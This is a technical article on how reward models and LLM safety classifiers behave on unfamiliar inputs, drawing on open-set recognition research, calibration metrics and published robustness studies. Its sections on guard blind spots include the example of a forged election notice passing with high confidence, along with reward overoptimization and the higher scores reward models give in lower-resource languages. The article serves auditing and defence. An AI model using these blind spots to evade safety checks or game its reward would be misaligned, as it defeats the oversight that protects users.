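# Open-set recognition lessons for reward models and safety classifiers

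## Reward models, safety classifiers and inputs outside their training data

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people prefer. A safety classifier, or guard, labels messages entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots, and guards mainly to screen their messages once the public has access. Both are usually language models that developers have retrained on a finite set of labelled examples. They return an answer for any text, including text that resembles none of those examples, and most give no sign that the text was unfamiliar.

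Computer-vision researchers encountered this problem with image classifiers, and in 2013 some of them formally defined it under the name open-set recognition. Their terms also apply to reward models and safety classifiers, but don't always fit exactly, because a safety classifier has only two classes and a reward model has none.

### How a reward model gets its score

The training data for a reward model are pairs. Someone (a person, or often another language model) compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Nobody gives either response a grade. To get from choices to grades, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a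 textbook on the subject, rewrites each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which gives

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r_i - r_j.$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns the gap $d$ between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

The score $r$ comes from a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a number. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the pairs, where the loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

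Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains the scattering of light, response B attributes the color to reflections from the sea, and the annotator picks A. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would raise A's score and lower B's by much more.

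Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. As Lambert points out, only differences count, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and no level on the scale stands for "good". The 0.82 describes how lopsided the preference between A and B should be, not how relevant the reward model's training is to the question. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, notes that standard reward models make only point predictions and leave out the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

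*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test for reward models, lists several ways developers use these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-n selection, which involves no training, the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In filtering, developers score candidate training examples and discard the lowest-scoring ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, groups the uses similarly.

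All of these uses keep whatever scores high, which makes errors on unfamiliar text more harmful than an average error rate would suggest. Even if a reward model scores strange responses too low as often as too high, the responses selected will mostly be those it scored too high. With n = 16, one large overestimate is enough to determine which response the user receives. In RLHF, the chatbot's responses also change during training and may move outside the range of text that the pairs covered. If the score keeps rising while true quality falls, the result is called overoptimization.

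Malik and colleagues also found that the reward model that scores highest on a benchmark is not reliably the best one for RLHF. Performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the chatbot come from different model lineages. The reward model's unfamiliarity with the chatbot's outputs could explain the drop, but the finding does not establish the cause.

### How a guard reaches a verdict

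In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a design that many later guards share. Working at Meta, they retrained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 13,997 prompts and responses that the company's red team had labelled. The guard's input contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the message violates.

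The same safety classifier can check both the user's prompt and the chatbot's response. The system can refuse to pass an unsafe prompt to the chatbot, and it can block an unsafe response. Checking the response may still work when a user has tricked the chatbot.

A guard model's label comes from the raw scores, or logits, that the language model assigns to each possible next token. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which takes the logits of the two label tokens, ignores every other token, and normalises the two into probabilities.

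$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

With logits of 3.0 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe", the probability is $\sigma(2.0) \approx 0.88$. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the guard flags this message. Like the reward model's formula, this one takes the sigmoid of a difference, so it discards the absolute size of the logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give 0.88, and so do logits of −7 and −9, although in the second case the model may have scored both words as poor continuations.

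The two probabilities always add up to one, so no probability is left for a third answer. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that softmax, the general form of this normalisation, "by construction cannot return *none of the known classes*". *Granite Guardian* (2024) refines the calculation for a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether there is a risk. It adds up the probabilities of all the likely tokens that contain "yes", regardless of capitalisation and spacing, and does the same for "no". This should give a steadier estimate, but it still allows only the same two outcomes.

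For such a guard, "safe" means that the content breaks none of the stated rules. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in the input and changed the label to "safe", so that developers could switch categories off. A threat of violence therefore counts as "safe" when violence is not on the list.

### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

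*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise dogs using pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a standard method of the time, draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals, as far from both as possible. It labels everything on the dog side "dog", however distant from any dog in the training set. A picture of a raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier labels it a dog. The boundary is sensible for telling dogs from frogs, but most of the dog side is empty. The paper formalises this problem as open space risk, the share of a class's territory that lies far from any training example. It requires a classifier used where unfamiliar inputs can appear to be able to reject inputs as well as sort them.

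In the terms that Dhamija and colleagues use, dogs are a known class. Frogs and birds are known unknowns, which the classifier should reject and which have examples in the training set. Raccoons are unknown unknowns, which appear only after training. In the same paper, Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the ten handwritten digits and then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The network gave most of the characters a high probability of being some digit. Adding Latin letters to the training set as an extra "background" class helped only partly. Most of the Devanagari characters then fell into the background region, but many still overlapped with digits, some at high probability.

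For Llama Guard, the known classes are its six harm categories. The benign messages in its training set serve as known unknowns, or samples of "none of the above", and a harm that nobody listed is an unknown unknown. The digit network correctly rejects a strange character by assigning it to the background class, but a guard that assigns a strange message to its background class lets the message through.

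Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, add a fourth category, unknown knowns, for classes that have a description but no training examples. Safety classifiers often encounter such classes. For example, an operator who adds a rule to Llama Guard's list of categories without retraining the model is asking it to recognise a class from a description alone. The scheme fits reward models less well, because their nearest equivalent of a known class is the range of prompts and responses that their training pairs cover, and no label marks where that range ends.

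### Unknown, out of distribution, or merely uncertain

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers often use the overlapping names of three tasks interchangeably. A safety classifier might be trained only on English examples of violence, weapons and drugs.

Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes and flagging those that belong to none of them. Suppose a safety classifier was not trained on election fraud, and a user asks for a forged notice that sends voters to the wrong polling place. The request's language and format are ordinary, but an open-set classifier would flag it because its type of harm is not one of the trained classes.

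Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same kind of data as the training set. If a safety classifier was trained without Yoruba text, an OOD detector should flag a banana bread recipe written in Yoruba, even though the recipe is harmless. The flag is a reason to distrust the classifier's verdict, but it isn't evidence of harm.

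Abstaining near a decision boundary handles inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. A classifier might score "How do I make my ex regret leaving me?" at 0.52 unsafe, and the system could abstain and send the message to a person. Geng and colleagues stress that a classifier with this kind of reject option still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also addresses ambiguity with a third label, "controversial", for responses that are not explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience. The election request would not necessarily receive this label.

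The most likely mistake in building a safety classifier is to treat the ambiguous case as if it represented the other two. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, says that "Uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. The Devanagari characters that were classified as digits are an example.

The distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection is loose and partly a matter of convention. According to *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023), open-set researchers usually split one dataset and hold some classes back for testing, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and use entirely different ones as the unfamiliar data. A detector that separates two datasets may be picking up differences in style or source, so a good result there does not guarantee a good result on a category of harm held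 out of training.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity and the measures of error

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the assumption behind using safety classifiers at scale, which is that future inputs will resemble the ones used for calibration. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near-OOD if they differ slightly from the training data, for instance in topic or language, and far-OOD if they differ greatly. For a classifier trained on 10,000 English messages about six harms, 500 English messages about a seventh harm would be a near-OOD test, and 500 strings of 50 random tokens would be a far-OOD test.

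Inputs can be near-OOD in several ways. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains guards to work across different input formats, distinguishes new content, new policies, new data formats and new combinations of familiar elements. For guards, near-OOD inputs probably matter more than far-OOD ones, such as random tokens, which are seldom harmful. A reward model needs testing on both, because RLHF can push a chatbot's output far from normal text.

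A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. If a test set has 100 harmful and 900 benign messages, a guard that passes 8 of the harmful ones and flags 27 of the benign ones has a miss rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms. Both rates depend on which messages are in the test set, so a low miss rate on familiar harms does not mean the rate will be low on new ones.

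Calibration error (ECE, for expected calibration error) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a classifier might return 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80% are right, and 200 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is then 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. The same formula gives a reward model's ECE, using its predicted preference probabilities, such as the 0.82 in the sky example.

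Real guards do about this badly. The best guard that Liu and colleagues tested on prompts had an average ECE of 14.4%, and several of the guards they tested made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 8.75% for the best-calibrated guard in a more recent comparison. It also reports the share of all test examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This figure is arguably more useful to an auditor, because a rule that refers doubtful cases to a person won't catch those errors. Separate models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct have the same weakness. On datasets outside their training, the best ECE in *CorrectGuard* (2026) was 0.206, a gap of about 20 points between confidence and accuracy.

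AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC because the ranking would stay the same, so AUROC does not measure calibration or supply a threshold.

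### Two failures

A scorer can err in either direction on unfamiliar text. It may give a good but unusual response a low reward, or flag a harmless message in an unfamiliar dialect. These errors do harm, but it is more dangerous for a scorer to give a bad response a high reward or fail to flag a harmful message.

A reward model can give a high reward to a bad response of an unfamiliar kind. Suppose a chatbot writes four responses to a medical question. Three are ordinary answers and score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The fourth is a page of confident headings that never answers the question, in a style absent from the reward model's training pairs, and it scores 3.8. Best-of-n selection would return the fourth response, and RLHF would make the chatbot more likely to write that way again. The score alone doesn't show whether the training data support it.

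In the other, the guard classifies an unfamiliar kind of harmful message as safe. For the forged polling notice, it might produce logits of 6.0 for "safe" and 1.0 for "unsafe", which give a 0.993 probability that the request is safe. The guard would then let the notice through, and a rule that sends verdicts below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would not catch it.

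## Finding out what the training objective leaves undefined

A guard can pass the forged polling notice, and a reward model can give 3.8 to a page of empty headings, even when their training losses are close to zero. The loss is an average over training examples, and neither text was one of them. Before running a scorer, an auditor can therefore learn a good deal about it by working out which outputs the loss and architecture determine and which they leave undefined.

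### The open-set objective

Scheirer and colleagues turned open space risk into a formula. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where a classifier gives input $x$ the label of interest, and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space, far from any known example, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples with that label. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

which is the volume of open space that receives the label, divided by the whole volume that receives it.

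For a guard, open space risk matters most for the label "safe". A toy guard might read a single feature of each message, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its benign training messages fall between 20 and 30, its harmful ones between 50 and 60, and it labels everything below 40 safe. The "safe" region is 40 units long and only 10 of them contain training messages, so the open space risk is 30/40, or 0.75.

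The open-set objective adds this risk to the empirical risk $R_E$, which is the error on the training data, with a weight $\lambda_r$:

$$\min_f \; \bigl\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \bigr\}$$

The toy guard could avoid all open space risk by labeling no message safe, but the empirical term would penalize it for misclassifying every benign training message.

Ordinary training minimizes only the empirical risk $R_E$, or a smooth substitute for it such as the Bradley-Terry loss. The toy guard's cut at 40 produces no training errors. A stricter rule, which calls a message safe only between 20 and 30, also produces none, and its open space risk is zero. Both rules have the same empirical risk, so minimizing it gives no reason to choose the stricter one. Developers often add a penalty that favors simpler functions, but a simple function isn't necessarily cautious. The support vector machine in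 the dog example has about the simplest boundary possible, yet it labels half of all space "dog".

Adding $R_O$ to the loss is hard because, as *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) explains, it requires defining $O$ and finding a version of the risk that a computer can calculate. One proposal the paper describes draws a ball of fixed radius around every training example and counts everything outside the balls as open, but text has no obvious radius or volume. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) measures open space among a network's hidden representations, which are lists of numbers. That would suit a language model better, but under the paper's definition a point is open only if its score for the label is lower than the training examples' scores, allowing for a margin. If a guard gave an unfamiliar message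 a 0.999 probability of being safe, the message would probably count as well supported, which is the opposite of what the polling notice requires.

### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about how badly one large family of networks can behave in the unconstrained region. These networks are classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

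The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$, which traces a ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it later. As there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region, and the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is

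$$\alpha\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_l).$$

If $k$ is the class with the largest slope, its lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. Identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network.

Suppose that one logit's lead over the other in a two-class network is $0.3\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 5$ the lead is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, while at $\alpha = 20$ the lead is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence further along the ray. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far along the ray have high confidence.

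Hein and colleagues then measured how far they had to scale images of random noise before ordinary classifiers became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. Scaling pushes most of these images outside the valid range of pixel values. When the researchers moved them back into that range, each of the four ordinary classifiers was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

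Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data, because the influence of each training example fades with distance. The extreme confidence of ReLU networks therefore comes from how they extrapolate, and other classifiers need not have it.

### From pixels to tokens

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because a user can't multiply a prompt by 50. The model looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors, and a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many inputs. Some input must therefore have the highest score, but this fact is nearly useless because the possible inputs include a huge number of nonsense strings.

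A more informative limit comes from the normalization layer that most language models apply just before the last layer (the output head), which produces the score. The bound below follows from the definition of that normalization layer, not from an experiment.

Let $z$ be the model's internal vector at the last token, with $n$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Layer normalization replaces each entry with $\tilde z_j = (z_j - \mu)/s$. The squared length of the new vector is

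$$\sum_j \tilde z_j^2 = \frac{\sum_j (z_j-\mu)^2}{s^2} = \frac{n s^2}{s^2} = n,$$

so every text, familiar or not, produces a vector of length $\sqrt n$. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_j$ and adds a learned offset $b_j$, and the head takes a weighted sum with weights $w_j$ and adds a constant $b_0$. Writing $u_j = w_j g_j$, and collecting everything that doesn't depend on the text into $r_0 = \sum_j w_j b_j + b_0$, the score is $r = r_0 + u \cdot \tilde z$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

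$$|r - r_0| \le \|u\|\sqrt{n}.$$

Many models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, and the same bound holds. It also holds for the gap between a guard's two logits, with the difference between the two labels' weights in place of $w$. Multiplying $z$ by a positive constant doesn't change $\tilde z$, so moving outward along a ray in this last space doesn't change the score, and the mechanism behind Hein's theorem fails there.

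The bound is loose, though. With $n = 4096$ and $\|u\| = 0.5$, the score can lie anywhere within 32 of $r_0$. If ordinary responses score between −3 and 5, strange text could still outscore all of them by a wide margin. For a guard, a logit gap of 32 gives a probability that differs from 1 by about $10^{-14}$. A language-model guard can't be arbitrarily confident, but under this bound it can still be confident enough to do the same damage.

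In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied idealized, infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output within a limit that depends on the training set. Without it, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit away from the data. The researchers also trained small real networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training set. The networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation and those without it 31%, although the two kinds were almost equally accurate on smaller proteins.

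The same paper shows that this stability does not come from the loss. Even with normalization, no single limit on the output holds across all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well. This is consistent with the derivation above, where $\|u\|$ is finite for any particular model but fitting the data does not by itself cap it. Ziomek and colleagues also warn that a bounded prediction need not be correct. A language model's score on far-OOD text is bounded above and below, but the training objective doesn't determine where it falls between those bounds.

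### The free constant in a reward model

A reward model has a further gap, which exists even for familiar prompts. Adding one number to all its scores changes nothing, but the number doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt $x$, and define new scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Both responses in a training pair, the chosen $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$, answer the same prompt, so

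$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a loss of $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the same result and adds that the data do not determine the reward outside the range they cover.

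Suppose a developer filters a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 5. The two responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and the two responses to another score 12 and 11. The filter discards both responses to the first prompt and keeps both responses to the second. No annotator compared responses across the two prompts, so the preference data don't support that decision. In practice, $c(x)$ probably doesn't vary wildly between similar prompts, because one set of weights computes all the scores. But this regularity comes from the network and its initial weights, and it hasn't been checked against preference labels.

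For the same reason, an absolute score alone cannot show that an input is unfamiliar. A score of −8 might belong to a terrible response to an ordinary prompt, or to a decent response to a prompt whose constant is −10. Finding out whether real reward models give unfamiliar inputs unusual scores requires testing.

Best-of-n selection compares responses to a single prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels, but the training loss can still leave score differences between those responses undefined. This can happen with any property that the two responses in every training pair have in common. Suppose annotators only ever compared prose with prose and pages of headings with pages of headings. Adding 5 to the score of every page of headings would then leave the training loss unchanged. A chatbot may well write both kinds of response to one prompt, and best-of-n would choose between them using a difference that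 no training pair constrained. This is arguably the more serious gap, because it affects the comparisons that reward models are supposed to be good at.

Two common remedies have limited effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reward centering, which subtracts a running mean from the scores. This shifts the whole scale but leaves the differences in $c(x)$ between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting scores into probabilities with an extra calibration layer before using them to decide what is safe. A developer could then interpret a cutoff as a probability, but only for inputs like those used to fit the layer.

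### Where a guard's verdict falls by default

A safety classifier's training labels apply to single messages, so its outputs can be compared across prompts, unlike a reward model's scores. But the classifier has no third answer, so P(safe) and P(unsafe) must add up to one even for a string of random tokens.

Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative that gives each label its own sigmoid, so that both probabilities can be low. Logits of −3 for "safe" and −5 for "unsafe" would become 0.05 and 0.007, meaning "neither". These probabilities are meaningful only if the developer trained the guard to produce them. An auditor can't get them from an existing guard by changing the formula, because its training fixed only the gap between the two logits. Adding 10 to both logits would leave the loss and the verdict unchanged, but the separate sigmoids would then give 0.999 and 0.993, meaning "both".

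Because the guard must answer, it matters which answer it favors when it finds little evidence. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that image classifiers respond to unfamiliar objects mainly through the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all through the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six classes of images and tested it on four others. Images from the known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from the new classes strongly activated about six. For another network, they examined the test image with the most novel score. Missing familiar features accounted for 6.2 points of the fall in its top logit, while the presence of features that count against the class accounted for only 0.13.

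In an image classifier, missing features lower the top logit, which a detector can pick up. If guards work similarly, which is an inference from images to text, missing features are harder to interpret. The features familiar to a guard include signs of harm such as threats, weapons and drug names, which innocent messages also lack. The forged polling notice contains none of these, but it does contain dates, addresses and polite official language, which probably appeared in many benign messages in the guard's training data. The guard may therefore classify the notice as safe with high confidence, rather than only weakly defaulting to safe.

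Text that resembles neither the benign nor the harmful training messages is a different case. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward a constant close to the best single guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that guess is the mix of labels in the training set. If 70% of a guard's training messages were safe, the guess would be P(safe) = 0.7, and with a threshold of 0.5 the guard would let the unfamiliar message through.

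The pattern appeared across eight datasets, mostly of images but also of product reviews, which were classified by DistilBERT, a small language model. Kang and colleagues trace it to the network's hidden features, which shrink in the later layers when the input is unfamiliar, so that the constants in each layer dominate the output. Hein and colleagues' seemingly contradictory theorem concerns inputs scaled without limit, while Kang's experiments used more realistic changes, such as noise or a new drawing style. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. A guard built on a language model also inherits preferences between words from its earlier training, so the label mix is only a first estimate of its default.

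A network's default output on unfamiliar inputs depends on what the developer trains it to predict. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the payoff of each possible action on a ten-class image task, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without any information about the image, the best prediction is a payoff of −3.5 for every label, so abstaining has the highest predicted payoff. The network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, whereas a standard classifier never did.

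A guard may still contain some of the information it needs. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, and that these weights discard information that could identify unknown ones. For example, a language model may well represent that a message concerns voting procedures, but if this never helped separate safe from unsafe training messages, it will barely affect the verdict. Not all the information a guard needs can be recovered this way. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the underlying network captures poorly.

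### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can answer most of these questions from the training data, the loss function and the weights, without testing the scorer on new inputs.

1. Does the loss contain any term for inputs far from the training examples, or only the error on those examples?
2. Which changes to the scores would leave the loss the same? For a reward model, look for properties that both responses in every pair share, such as the prompt, the language or the format.
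3. Does anyone apply a fixed cutoff to rewards from different prompts? If so, find out which data justify it.
4. Is there a normalization layer directly before the output head? If so, compute $\|u\|\sqrt n$ and compare it with the spread of scores on ordinary text.
5. Can the scorer return "neither", and was that ever the correct answer in training?
6. What share of a guard's training messages were safe, and would that share, read as a probability, pass the guard's threshold?
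7. Which languages, formats and kinds of harm will the scorer meet in use that its training data lack? Test those first.

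## Testing a reward model on unfamiliar text

The training loss does not determine many of a reward model's scores, but the network still computes a score for any text, so an auditor can run it to see those scores. In the simplest tests, the auditor picks the unfamiliar text in advance, without training a chatbot against the reward model or searching for text that it scores highly.

Accuracy, confidence and score level are all worth recording, because they don't always change together. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Confidence is the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores. Score level is the average score. Suppose a developer translates the two answers about the blue sky into Hindi, and their scores go from 2.0 and 0.5 to 6.0 and 5.2. Accuracy is unchanged because the reward model still ranks the better answer first, but its confidence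 has dropped from 0.82 to 0.69 and the average score has risen by 4.35.

### Typos and paraphrases

For mild changes, such as typos, irrelevant details in the prompt or a new response format, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, propose a paired statistical test. The auditor takes $N$ labeled pairs and makes an altered copy of each. For pair $i$, $M_i$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct preference, and $M'_i$ is the same probability for the altered copy. The drop is $\Delta M_i = M_i - M'_i$. Writing $\overline{\Delta M}$ for the average drop and $s$ for the standard deviation of the drops, the auditor computes

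$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad e = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{s}.$$

The auditor uses the statistic $t$ to judge whether the drop could be an accident of the sample. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The auditor therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times, and the p-value is the share of these trials that give a $t$ at least as large as the real one. The effect size $e$ shows whether the drop is large enough to matter. A reward model fails only if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, and $e$ is above a tolerance that the auditor sets.

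Suppose that typos lower the probability by 0.05 on average over 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $t$ is 5, which would almost never happen by chance, and $e$ is 0.25. The reward model fails if the tolerance is 0.2 and passes if it is 0.3, and Zang and colleagues give no default. They test ten kinds of alteration, and ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To correct for this, they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

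The test can find a weakness before any ranking flips, but it counts every loss of confidence as a fault. That is fair for typos, which don't change which response is better, but less fair for bigger changes. If a reward model ranks unfamiliar text less accurately, its confidence should drop too, so the auditor should check accuracy alongside $\Delta M$.

A reward model can become much less accurate when responses are reworded, even if their meaning stays the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on a dataset of general chat comparisons (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the reward models lost about a third of their advantage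 over guessing.

The average gap between the two scores barely changed, from 1.01 to 0.98. This doesn't show whether the reward models were too confident, because Razin and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of the rewards on the same dataset. If paraphrasing had halved every reward, the normalized gap would have stayed the same, even though a raw gap of 2 would have shrunk to 1 and the confidence would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.73.

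The same experiments show that a reward model's design affects which kinds of unfamiliar text it scores correctly. The standard design adds an extra layer to a language model. Some developers instead use an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable it is under a trained chatbot than under the original model. In a small controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both designs to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Both designs were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the standard reward models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. On mathematics and code, however, implicit reward models trained on chat were 72.0% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the standard design. An auditor therefore can't assume that results from one design will hold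 for the other.

### The same answers in other languages

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early test of a reward model on translated text. They used one OpenAssistant reward model, small by current standards, and pairs of English summaries like those in its training data. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. The averages were as follows:

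| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses caused most of the decline in performance. Accuracy fell by almost seven points, and the calibration error rose by more than five because confidence fell less than accuracy. Accuracy was similar across the three languages, between 65.2% and 66.4% when only the responses were translated. Some of the drop may come from the translation program, which could have made good summaries harder to distinguish from slightly worse ones.

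Translating only the prompt lowered accuracy by two points but improved calibration. The drop may be small because both responses share the same prompt, so much of its effect on the scores cancels, or, more worryingly, because the reward model makes little use of the prompt. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy dropped less than they expected even when the prompt consisted of random words, which favors the second explanation. A summary's quality depends on the text it summarizes, so a reward model that judges summaries well should be much less accurate without that text.

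Later measurements also show lower accuracy outside English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that an implicit reward model trained in English was right on 71% of English pairs, 69% of French, 67% of German, 62% of Russian and 61% of Spanish. Translating the non-English responses into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable. *mR3* (2025), which presents reward models for many languages, also notes that existing ones still perform worse outside English.

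Score levels show a different and arguably more serious problem. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using human-checked translations. The models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top and English was at the bottom. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81, where −1 means the two orders are exact opposites.

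Accuracy doesn't reveal this, because both responses in a pair are in the same language and an equal shift in their scores cancels out. One reward model correctly ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But with a single cutoff for all languages, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted the premise. That answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a cutoff between those scores would block it in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

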